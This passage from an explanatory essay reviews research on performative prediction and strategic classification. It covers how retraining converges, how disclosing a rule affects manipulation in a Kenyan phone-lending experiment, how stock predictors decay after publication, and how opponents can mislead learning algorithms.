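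This solution works only if raising a score is equally hard for everyone. If half of the applicants can't raise their scores at all, the school makes 100 mistakes at any cutoff from 60 to 80. At 60 it accepts 100 unqualified applicants, at 80 it rejects 100 qualified ones, and at 70 it makes 50 mistakes of each kind.

### Features that are expensive to fake

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for a broad class of problems in which each set of features has a difficulty score, and the effort of moving to a harder set equals the difference in scores. The best rule then ranks people by the difficulty of their features and adds a margin for gaming. It ignores any feature that people can change without effort, however well that feature predicted outcomes before.

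"Strategic Classification" tested its method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. It assumed that a spammer could easily change the number of words in a tip, but would lose revenue by removing a link or a phone number. The method classified tips more accurately than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the classifier only a little, and even when these assumptions were wrong. The spammers' reactions were simulated, so the test doesn't show that real spammers respond this way.

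For more complicated costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

They warn that secrecy can fail as a defense because a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Secrecy can also harm the people the forecaster wants to accept. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study a system that applies a fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates for different groups. In their model, complete secrecy about the constraint makes people put more effort into changing their features and reduces the number of qualified people accepted. If people know which constraints are possible, they can learn the actual one from repeated decisions.

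People who change their features in response to a model may also really improve. A student who studies more raises her score and becomes better qualified, but one whose parents buy books she never reads only raises her score. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. The forecaster has to find out which features cause success, while ordinary prediction only requires features that correlate with it.

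### Models judged on the data they produce

Strategic classification explains people's reactions by what they stand to gain or lose. Performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020, is more general. It assumes only that the data depend on the model in use. It describes this dependence with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after people react to a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

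The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about a single case z, for example by the squared error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produced. Testing for optimality requires comparing each model on its own data, while testing for stability requires only the data from the current model.

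A cutoff of 80 is both optimal and stable for the school, but retraining from 60 would not reach it. At 60, many unqualified applicants have raised their scores to exactly the cutoff. If the school later learns who was qualified and retrains its rule, the new cutoff will be slightly higher. Applicants then raise their scores to match, and the cutoff rises again with each retraining. Once the cutoff reaches 70, the applicants scoring exactly 70 include 100 who are qualified and 100 who are not. Rejecting them all would cause as many mistakes as accepting them all, so retraining stops raising the cutoff. It stays at 70, where the school makes 100 mistakes, while a cutoff of 80 would produce none.

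Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no reason to change it. A forecaster can check whether its model is stable by collecting new data, retraining, and seeing whether the model improves. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder, because the current data do not show how people would react to other models.

The framework extends the fixed points of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon from a single public forecast to a model that makes a separate prediction for each person. Both the features and the outcomes can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, and some applicants also change their payment habits to look safer. The bank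 might deal with the effect of the rate by predicting default separately for each interest rate, much like the conditional forecasts described earlier, but the change in habits is harder to fix.

### When retraining settles

Suppose an agency forecasts each year how much the price of onions will rise by harvest. Farmers react like the participants in the self-correcting laboratory markets, so a higher forecast leads to a lower price. If the agency forecasts a rise of θ percent, the actual rise averages 30 + aθ percent, where a is negative. Each year, the agency retrains by using the average rise under its last forecast as its next forecast.

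| Forecast | Weak reaction (a = −0.5) | Strong reaction (a = −1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 15 | −6 |
| Third | 22.5 | 37.2 |
| Fourth | 18.8 | −14.6 |
| Fifth | 20.6 | 47.6 |
| Forecast that would come true | 20 | 13.6 |

Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20 when the reaction is weak, but increases its distance from 13.6 by 20% when the reaction is strong.

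The general theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. This distance is how far the data points would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model. When γ is high, even models close to the best one have clearly higher loss.

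These quantities limit how much one round of retraining can change the model:

1. If two models differ by a distance of 1, the data they produce differ by at most ε.
2. This difference in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ.
3. A change of that size moves the best model by at most εβ/γ.

If the ratio εβ/γ, often called ρ, is below 1, each round therefore reduces the model's distance from the stable point to at most ρ times its previous value. In the onion example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of a, so ρ is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

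The sensitivity is higher when people can change their features more easily. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) models people who weigh the benefit of a higher score against a penalty of c times the squared distance they move. Their features then shift by θ/(2c), so halving c doubles the shift. Retraining that used to converge could stop converging if, for example, a new tool made applications easier to rewrite.

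### A fixed point that retraining misses

With the strong reaction, a forecast of 13.6 would still come true. The forecasts swing because retraining overshoots this fixed point every time. If the agency moved its forecast only halfway toward each new result, the forecasts would be 30, 12, 13.8 and 13.6.

The model could also calculate the correct forecast from its first two attempts. A forecast of 30 produced a result of −6, and a forecast of −6 produced 37.2, so the result falls by 1.2 for each point added to the forecast. At that rate, the forecast and the result are equal at about 13.6.

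A less satisfactory method is to add a penalty for large forecasts, which raises γ. If the penalty is half the squared forecast, the agency's best choice each year is two thirds of the last result. This lowers ρ to 0.8, so retraining converges, but to a forecast of 11.1 when the actual rise is 16.7. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that forcing convergence in this way can eliminate the meaningful solutions.

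In the original onion example, the stable forecast is also optimal if the price is equally variable whatever the agency forecasts. Suppose instead that, with the weak reaction, the variance of the price is nine times the forecast. A forecast of 20 is right on average and has an average squared error of 180. A forecast of 18 is 3 points too low, because the price then averages 21, but its average squared error is only 171 (a variance of 162, plus 9 for the miss). The optimal forecast is 18, but it is not stable, because retraining on the data it produces would raise it to 21.

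### Why many parameters make the search hard

Retraining slows down as ρ approaches 1, the point at which it can start to fail. Halving the distance to the stable model can take seven rounds of retraining when ρ is 0.9, and 69 when it is 0.99. Anagnostides and colleagues show that other methods can efficiently find an approximately stable model when ρ is at or very slightly above 1. Beyond that, the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in games where the players' interests are only partly opposed. Computer scientists know no efficient method for either problem and think one is unlikely to exist.

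The problem is hard even if the loss is a squared error and the data respond along a straight line, as in the onion example, but here the model has many parameters, each confined to a range such as 0 to 1. The forecaster could solve a set of linear equations if there were no limits, but with them it also has to work out which parameters belong at the bottom of their range, at the top or in between. For 20 parameters, trying every combination would mean checking about 3.5 billion cases.

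Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any method that learns only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. For strategic classification, even finding a rule that can't be improved by changing a single decision is probably intractable. These results concern the hardest possible populations, and a real one may be much easier.

### Training on all past data

The convergence theorem does not apply when people's outcomes jump at a cutoff. Such jumps are common because organizations often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so their actual chance of graduating jumps at that point.

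The Covid example has the same kind of jump at a forecast of one half. If an outbreak counts as 1 and no outbreak as 0, a forecaster that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

A forecaster that uses the average of all past outcomes does better. If it starts at 0, its next forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7, gradually approaching one half. Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result for training methods with "no regret", meaning that over time the method's average loss is almost as low as that of the best single model on the same data. Choosing at random among all the models such a method has produced gives a stable mixture, however the population reacts. Many ordinary methods have no regret, including gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each new case. Farina and Perdomo suggest that this is why common training practices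 prevent runaway feedback.

But a stable mixture may have little predictive value. In the example, each forecast is eventually close to one half and each outcome is 0 or 1, so the squared error is about 0.25. No forecast could do better against this reaction. In other cases, a much better model may exist, as in Perdomo's example of the calibrated forecaster with the worst possible error. The no-regret guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to comparisons between models on the data already collected.

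### A limited number of deployments

An organization has to put a model into use to learn how people react to it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, a second paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), describes a large social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

They give a method that finds a stable mixture after roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε, which earlier stood for the sensitivity, is now the largest improvement another model could make on the mixture's own data. The method repeatedly deploys a model, observes how people react and rules out some of the remaining models. For 10 parameters and an ε of 0.001, it needs about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A method whose ε is inversely proportional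 to the number of deployments would need about 1,000. At 30 releases a year, the first method would take a little over two years and the second would take 33, during which people may change for unrelated reasons.

When high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case. The number of deployments needed then grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which rules out such a guarantee for a model with millions of parameters.

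When ρ is at most 1 and the theorem's other conditions hold, the forecaster can average the parameters of all the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo prove that this works even when ρ is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail.

### How much data a reliable range needs

A model that cannot predict an outcome exactly may still be able to give a range that contains it 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, a common method for doing this, sets the range using the model's errors on past cases. If 90% of those errors were smaller than 5, the range is the forecast plus or minus about 5. This works only if the new cases resemble the old ones, so the range can be too narrow when people change their behavior in response to the model.

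Mahrous and Di Pietro ask when such ranges can be reliable for a model that has reached a stable point. They measure sensitivity differently, using L for how much a change in the model can alter the probability of any event. When L is below 1, the data required grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)².

| Sensitivity L | Data needed, compared with no reaction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times |
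| 0.9 | 100 times |

In their lending example, a bank approves applicants whose credit score, from 0 to 1, is above a cutoff. L is the effect of a loan on an applicant's probability of repaying, multiplied by the density of scores. If a loan changes that probability by 20 percentage points and scores are spread evenly, L is 0.2 and the bank needs about 1.6 times as much data. If scores are four times as dense around the cutoff, L is 0.8 and the bank needs 25 times as much.

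Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee reliable and informative ranges for every population. Their proof uses two populations that are hard to tell apart. For example, suppose the probability of an event is always 1 percentage point above the forecast in one population, up to a maximum of 99%, and 1 point below it in the other, down to a minimum of 1%. A forecast of 50% produces 51% in the first and 49% in the second, yet the stable forecasts are 99% and 1%. For any fixed amount of data, the shift could be made too small to detect. A range that is reliable in both populations would then have to include both possible outcomes, which would make it uninformative.

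This is also a worst-case result. The onion agency could find its fixed point despite a strong reaction, because the reaction followed a simple pattern.

### People who respond imperfectly

In strategic classification, applicants know the rule exactly and make the easiest change that gets them accepted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that researchers usually assume people react rationally. Performative prediction does not need this assumption, because a distribution map can include any mistakes people make. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that its classic results instead require reactions to change smoothly.

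If everyone were perfectly informed and rational, the school's cutoff of 80 would leave nobody with a score between 60 and 80, and 200 people would have exactly 80. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt show in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that this assumption produces abrupt jumps in a population's response, which real data often do not contain. They argue that rules designed under this assumption are brittle.

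People may, for example, weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) adds this loss aversion to strategic classification, so some people forgo changes that would leave them better off. Suppose the school's applicants feel every loss twice as strongly. They will raise their scores by less than 10 points instead of 20. The cutoff of 80, which was perfect for rational applicants, rejects 100 qualified people. A cutoff of 60, which makes no allowance for gaming, accepts 100 unqualified ones. Correcting for fully rational applicants is therefore no better here than not correcting at all, while a cutoff of 70 would make no mistakes.

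People may also misjudge how much each feature matters, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models this behavior. For example, if a rule gives savings three quarters of the weight and income one quarter, a person who raises her income by 20 points gains only 5 points on the final score, while the same improvement in savings would have gained her 15. In the paper's user study, most participants responded suboptimally even after receiving an explanation of how much each feature counted.

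Such mistakes often weaken people's reaction to a rule, which makes retraining more likely to converge. People may even react the same way to every version of a model. For example, the job applicants who presented themselves as more analytical to an AI did not know what it valued. If a new version of the AI would not change how they describe themselves, the sensitivity of their reaction is close to zero, and a single round of retraining could correct for the shift.

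### Opponents who plan ahead

In the basic framework, people have no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that they always react to a model as if it were the first one deployed. Farina and Perdomo extend their stability result to populations whose reactions depend on every earlier model. An opponent who plans ahead also considers how her behavior will affect later models.

Suppose a shopper would pay up to 100 for a product, and a store charges her 80 this week. After retraining its model, the store will charge her 95 next week if she buys now and 50 if she refuses. Buying both times gains her 25 (20 this week and 5 next week), while refusing now and buying next week gains her 50, so she does better to refuse. If the store did not retrain its model, she would buy at 80 immediately. The same price therefore produces different data depending on how the store retrains its model, and a distribution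 map that depends only on the current model cannot represent this.

People sometimes give up money when an AI is learning from them, as in the ultimatum game experiments, though those participants may not have been planning ahead.

A no-regret method can still give the store a stable mixture of models. But the guarantee applies to the shopper's refusal at 80 just as it would to any other data. A store that predicted the refusal perfectly would have no reason to change its model, even though she refused only because the store was learning from her.

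## How fast do predictions lose their value outside the laboratory?

A model can lose accuracy for three reasons after people start using it. The people it predicts may adapt to it, the world may change for unrelated reasons, or the model may have overfit, meaning it learned chance patterns in its training data and was never as good as it looked. Field data usually mix all three, but two large studies come close to separating them. Stock-market predictors lost about a quarter of their returns before publication and more than half afterward. In Kenya, a standard rule that predicted people's characteristics from their phone use made errors 23% larger when participants could read the rule.

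### Stock predictors before and after publication

Finance researchers have found many characteristics, such as a recent rise in price, that predict which stocks will do better than others. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they calculated the monthly return of a trader who bought the 20% of stocks with the best forecasts and bet against the 20% with the worst.

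| Period | Average length | Estimated monthly return | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 27 years | 0.582% | |
| After those data end, before publication | 5 years | 0.432% | 26% |
| After publication | 13 years | 0.245% | 58% |

Overfitting should lower returns as soon as the original data end, because there is no reason for a chance pattern to continue. Publication should not add to that loss. The 26% decline before publication is therefore the most that overfitting can explain, and the further 32 percentage points probably come from traders who learned about the predictor from the paper. The effect of traders' learning may be larger, since some of them read drafts before publication.

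The timing of the first decline fits this explanation. In the first year after the original data ended, returns were about the same as before, whereas pure overfitting would have reduced them at once. Returns took two years after publication to fall further. They were about 0.4 percentage points below their original level in the third and fourth years, and about 0.34 points below it after the fifth. The estimates for single years are imprecise, but they suggest that traders took years to use up the profit from a published prediction.

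Cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds over the decades could also explain some of the decline, since they may have reduced the returns of every predictor, published or not. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of the others in the same month. The declines were then 31% before publication and 53% after it, which narrows the gap between them from 32 percentage points to about 23.

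Trading records also suggest that publication contributes to the loss of value. After a paper appeared, investors traded more in the stocks its predictor selected and bet more heavily against those with the worst forecasts. The predictor's returns also became more correlated with those of other published predictors and less correlated with those of unpublished ones, as they would if the same traders were using several published predictors at once.

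### Why some of the return survives

After publication, trading on the average predictor still earned about 3% a year before trading costs. Part of this may be a reward for risk. If investors demand a higher return for holding riskier stocks, they have no reason to accept a lower one after a paper reports the pattern.

Trading costs can also preserve part of a predictor's apparent return after traders learn of it. Suppose a predictor correctly shows that a $100 share is worth $106. Traders buy the share and push up its price, but if buying and holding it costs them $2, they stop at $104. The predictor still seems to earn $2 a share, but trading costs would use up that gain. McLean and Pontiff found that returns after publication were higher for predictors that mainly select stocks that are hard to trade or whose prices swing unpredictably.

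Individual predictors also vary widely around these averages. Earlier researchers had reported that the returns from buying stocks that had recently done well increased after a well-known 1993 paper on the strategy, while funds based on two other predictors, company size and a low price relative to the company's accounts, stopped beating the market.

The data end in 2013, before a trader could have a language model read every new finance paper on the day it appeared. AI-driven trading might therefore shorten the delay of two years or more. It could also increase overfitting, because a program can test thousands of predictors and keep those that worked by chance. If a predictor found by AI failed quickly, a fund that keeps its methods private would have difficulty telling whether rivals had copied it or it had never worked, because there would be no publication date to compare returns before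 and after.

### When too many forecasters compete

The traders who reduce a predictor's returns are rival forecasters. They use up the profit available from a forecast by trading on it too, not by trying to be unpredictable.

Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes this problem for investors whose success attracts imitators. His example is private equity, in which firms invest in companies that are not widely traded. Early firms did very well, smaller investors rushed to join them, and returns have recently been poor. He suggests that a good forecaster may have to predict the first rise and sell before the imitators' results disappoint. Levmore argues for this effect but does not measure it, and higher interest rates or bad luck could also lower returns.

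Competition can spoil the forecasts themselves, as a simulation shows. *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms* (Rupprecht and Vural, 2016) simulates 5,000 agents competing for a resource, such as food, that spreads through space and disappears as they eat it. Simple agents move in the direction in which food gets denser. Predictors calculate where the food will be, taking into account what everyone else will eat on the way.

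When predictors were few, they ate more per head than the simple agents. Their advantage shrank as more agents became predictors, and became a disadvantage once predictors made up roughly a third of the population. This happened at about 1,650 of the 5,000 agents for predictors that looked further ahead, and at 1,850 for those with a shorter horizon. When every agent was a predictor, they all ate less if they looked further ahead.

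The predictors failed even though they knew exactly how the food would spread and which of the other agents were predictors. Each new forecast of the others' movements changed where the predictors planned to go, which made the forecast wrong, and repeating the calculation never produced a fully stable answer. Real traders have much less information, and the threshold of one third applies only to this simulated world.

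### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that estimates of how people behave may no longer hold once a government uses them to choose a new policy. People's past behavior depended partly on the policies they expected at the time, and a new policy changes those expectations. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

Inflation and unemployment provide a standard example. Suppose unemployment fell in the past whenever inflation rose. This could have happened because firms mistook a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products and hired more workers. If a government now raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, firms will come to expect it and stop making the mistake. Unemployment will then stop falling when inflation rises, because the relationship depended on inflation being a surprise.

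Someone who wants to predict the effect of a new policy therefore needs to know why people behave as they do. One approach is to estimate what people want and how hard it is for them to change their behavior, then calculate what they will do under the new rules. Researchers have to measure the size and speed of the change in each case, because they can't derive either from Lucas's argument.

### Phone use and cash payments in Kenya

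*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) applied this approach to a machine-learning model and tested it on real people. At the time of the experiment, about 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from an app that decides how much to lend based on how the borrower uses her phone. The researchers built a similar app, and 1,557 people in Nairobi took part. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants cash based on its predictions of traits such as their income or intelligence.

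In some weeks, the payment did not depend on how participants used their phones, which gave the researchers a record of their ordinary behavior. In others, the app rewarded a single behavior. For example, it offered 12 shillings, then worth about 12 US cents, for every incoming call. The researchers used people's responses to estimate how much it costs to change each behavior, with the formula:

cost of changing a behavior by n units = ½ × c × n²

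Each additional unit of change in behavior costs more than the last, so people stop when the next unit would cost as much as it pays. The total change equals the reward per unit divided by c. The last column of the table shows this change for a reward of 1 cent per unit.

| Behavior | Estimated c, in cents | Predicted weekly change |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
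| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Number of people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 more |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |

By this formula, 20 extra texts cost a participant 7 cents in money and effort, and 20 extra calls cost 96 cents. Simple counts were generally easier to change than complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day. Rewarding one behavior could also affect another. When participants earned money for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call.

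Manipulation is harder to correct for when it is easier for some people than for others, as with the school's cutoff. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behavior found it about twice as easy as people at the 10th. A participant who sends few texts may therefore have a high income, or she may just be good at imitating someone who does.

The researchers then trained two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviors. For the standard rule, they assumed that people would go on using their phones as usual. For the manipulation-aware rule, they used the estimated costs to choose the weights that would predict best after people had reacted. The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for every call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for every text sent. The manipulation-aware rule added 0.542 cents per call and subtracted only 0.107 cents per text sent. It also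 replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

### Secret and disclosed rules

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if its formula predicted that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly chose some participants to see the formula and a calculator that showed how different behavior would affect the payment. The others learned only which characteristic the formula predicted.

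People who had not seen the formula were bad at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% for people who had seen it. The table shows the typical error for all the characteristics together, measured as the difference between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their true characteristics.

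| Condition | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, disclosed rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the manipulation-aware rule raised its error by 11%, to 9.3% above the error of the secret standard rule. When both rules were disclosed, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). When both were secret, their errors differed by only 2%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

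Because people were randomly assigned to see the formula or not, the increase in error after disclosure is good evidence of adaptation. Overfitting and ordinary changes in phone use would have affected both groups alike.

The rules were not very accurate to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. By a rough calculation, ignoring the phone data and paying everyone the same would have produced an error only about 1% larger than the standard rule's. Disclosure appeared to raise the standard rule's error for income by about 4%, although this estimate is imprecise. If it is right, the standard rule became less accurate after disclosure than paying everyone the same.

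Björkegren and colleagues also had trouble predicting how much people would manipulate their behavior. Their cost estimates implied that the standard rule's error would rise to $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was only $4.64. Their prediction for the manipulation-aware rule was much closer, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. A forecaster may therefore be able to build a rule that stays accurate under manipulation without knowing exactly how much people would manipulate a worse one.

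Retraining was less reliable, at least in simulations based on the estimated costs. A repeatedly retrained rule was nearly as good as the manipulation-aware one after about four rounds, but then got worse. The rule for intelligence eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining.

Few organizations could run an experiment like this to measure the costs, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess them. The guesses were generally too low and only loosely related to the measured costs (a correlation of 0.30). In the study's 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues calculate that the guesses would still reduce the error of a disclosed income rule, from $3.88 with no allowance for manipulation to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs. The guesses did not improve the rule for intelligence.

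### What makes decay fast or slow

Participants in Kenya could exploit a rule within a week because the researchers gave them the formula. Keeping the formula secret worked well over the same period, but a week is a short test. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a swindler who spent several months studying a phone lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to create data for its algorithm. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. A lender that monitored only its average accuracy might have noticed little wrong until that day.

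Disclosure can also do harm when it reaches only a few people who can help others benefit. In an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues report that after local officials in Colombia learned the rule that determined who could receive social benefits, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

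A prediction is especially fragile when people can change what they report without changing how they live. The same paper cites an experiment in Indonesia in which a census asked some households whether they owned a flat-screen television. The question led people to report 16% fewer of them in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer. Kenya's public health insurance now charges people a percentage of their predicted income, which a machine-learning system estimates from dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs onto the Poorest* (2026). Families could save money by leaving things out, unless officials check the answers.

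Sometimes people can change the outcome itself. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied bets on the price of Bitcoin at Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events. Someone who has bet on a rise can buy Bitcoin just before the contract ends and push the price up. After Polymarket introduced five-minute contracts, Bitcoin trading surged as they ended, and large price moves then reversed. The manipulators made large profits, mostly at the expense of small investors. Manipulation was largely absent from fifteen-minute contracts. One likely reason is that Bitcoin usually moves further in fifteen minutes than in five, so a trader would have to push the price further to change the result.

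A behavior can also become easier to change after a model is trained. A hiring model trained on cover letters people wrote themselves now has to assess letters written by AI. This may make it less accurate even if no applicant is trying to influence it, because many people would also use AI to write to a human recruiter. An employer could measure how much of the decline is a response to the model by telling a random group of applicants that an AI will read their letters, then comparing how well the letters predict job performance in each group. The experiments in which applicants presented themselves as more analytical to an AI suggest that there would be some response, but they did not measure later job performance.

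## Can the opponent mislead the model, and how can the forecaster guard against it?

An opponent who knows how a forecaster learns can sometimes gain more by misleading its model than by being unpredictable. The swindler who used data from 30 SIM cards to give a phone lender's model false evidence profited from what it learned. The forecaster can protect itself by relying less on its model, but it then gives up part of its predictive advantage.

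### Training the forecaster

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a player who knows they are repeatedly facing a learning algorithm. The algorithm is the forecaster here. It is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that in the long run its average payoff is at least roughly what it would have got by playing any single action throughout against the same moves by the player.

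Under mild assumptions, the opponent can provably always earn close to its commitment value, which is the most it could earn by announcing a mixed strategy in advance and letting the forecaster respond. It only has to play that strategy every round until the forecaster learns the best response. The commitment value is never below what the opponent would earn in a Nash equilibrium and is often above it, so the opponent can benefit from facing a forecaster that learns.

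In some games the opponent can do even better by changing its play halfway through. The table is a version of their example, with the opponent's payoff listed first. The 0.1 stands for a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Forecaster plays Left | Forecaster plays Middle | Forecaster plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

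The opponent wants to play Bottom while the forecaster plays Right. But if the opponent announces that it will play Bottom more than half of the time, the forecaster's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If the opponent announces that it will play Bottom exactly half of the time, the forecaster is willing to play Right, but the opponent's gains and losses cancel, so its commitment value is zero.

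Suppose instead that the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the forecaster always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Ignoring the first round, when the forecaster has no record to go on, the result is:

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Forecaster plays | Opponent earns | Forecaster earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
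| 501 to 550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551 to 1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

Middle's record is so bad after the first half (−500) that recovering takes the whole second half. The forecaster therefore avoids Middle throughout the second half, even though it is the best response in each of those rounds. The opponent averages 0.90 per round instead of zero.

The forecaster can't tell from its overall results that it was misled. It earned a total of zero, and no single action would have earned more over the whole game. But in the rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 450 more. An algorithm has no "swap regret" if, for every action, it would not have earned more by switching to another action in all the rounds where it played that one. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than its commitment value against such an algorithm, and an efficient method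 converts ordinary no-regret algorithms into this kind.

The opponent lost nothing in the first half of this game. In other cases it has to give something up to mislead the model, like the shopper who refused to buy so that the store would lower its price.

### Games in which training gains little

Deng and colleagues also prove that the opponent can't average more than its commitment value if the learner has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Matching pennies meets both conditions. The forecaster loses whatever the opponent wins, so a limit on the forecaster's regret also limits the opponent's winnings. A forecaster needs some randomness to guarantee such a limit, so one that always guesses the opponent's most frequent side can't guarantee it.

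The opponent can still gain a little from the way the model updates. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, describe a goalkeeper who leans toward the side that past penalties suggest he should cover. Suppose he starts at 50% and moves to 51% left after a kick to the left. If a goal is worth 1 to the kicker and a save −1, she now gains an average of 0.02 by shooting right, and her shot brings him back to 50%. By alternating sides, she averages 0.01 per kick. Learning algorithms usually make smaller adjustments as they gather data, so her gain per kick shrinks too. With a common schedule for those adjustments, her total gain grows with the square root of the number of kicks, so a hundred times as many kicks would bring only ten times the gain.

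Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that noise in the goalkeeper's records often doesn't protect him. Under certain conditions on the noise, a kicker who knows the goalkeeper's learning rule can still gain at the same square-root rate without seeing the errors in those records.

Outside zero-sum games, the best plan can be hard for the opponent to find. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), by the same two researchers, proves that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a fixed amount per round of the best sequence of moves, even when the opponent knows the learning rule exactly. This gives the forecaster only limited protection, because a plan can be far from the best and still be profitable, and the plan of playing Top and then Bottom took no elaborate calculation.

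### Imitating a different customer

An opponent can also mislead a forecaster about what the opponent wants. Researchers study this in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. The forecaster is the leader and does not know the follower's payoffs, so it tries different strategies and infers the payoffs from the follower's responses.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that we can read as a sale. The store's payoff is listed first.

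| | Customer buys | Customer goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Store charges the full price** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| **Store gives the product away** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.2 |

The store announces a probability of charging the full price, which amounts to setting a price between 0 and 1. The product is worth 1 to the customer, and going elsewhere is worth 0.2, so he will pay up to 0.8. A store that knew this would charge 0.8 and leave him with 0.2.

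While the store is learning, however, the customer can act as if going elsewhere were worth 0.9 and refuse every price above 0.1. The store concludes that 0.1 is the most he will pay and charges him that, so he gains 0.9 per purchase and the store gains only 0.1. The store's model predicts his choices perfectly, since he buys at 0.1 and refuses at 0.2, but it is wrong about what he would accept if he had nothing to gain by refusing.

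If the store tests each price from 0.1 to 0.9 once, in steps of 0.1, lying costs him a total of 2.1, because he turns down offers that would have left him better off. Each later purchase at 0.1 gains him 0.7 more than an honest customer gets, so he breaks even after three. Someone who expected to buy only once or twice more would do better to be honest.

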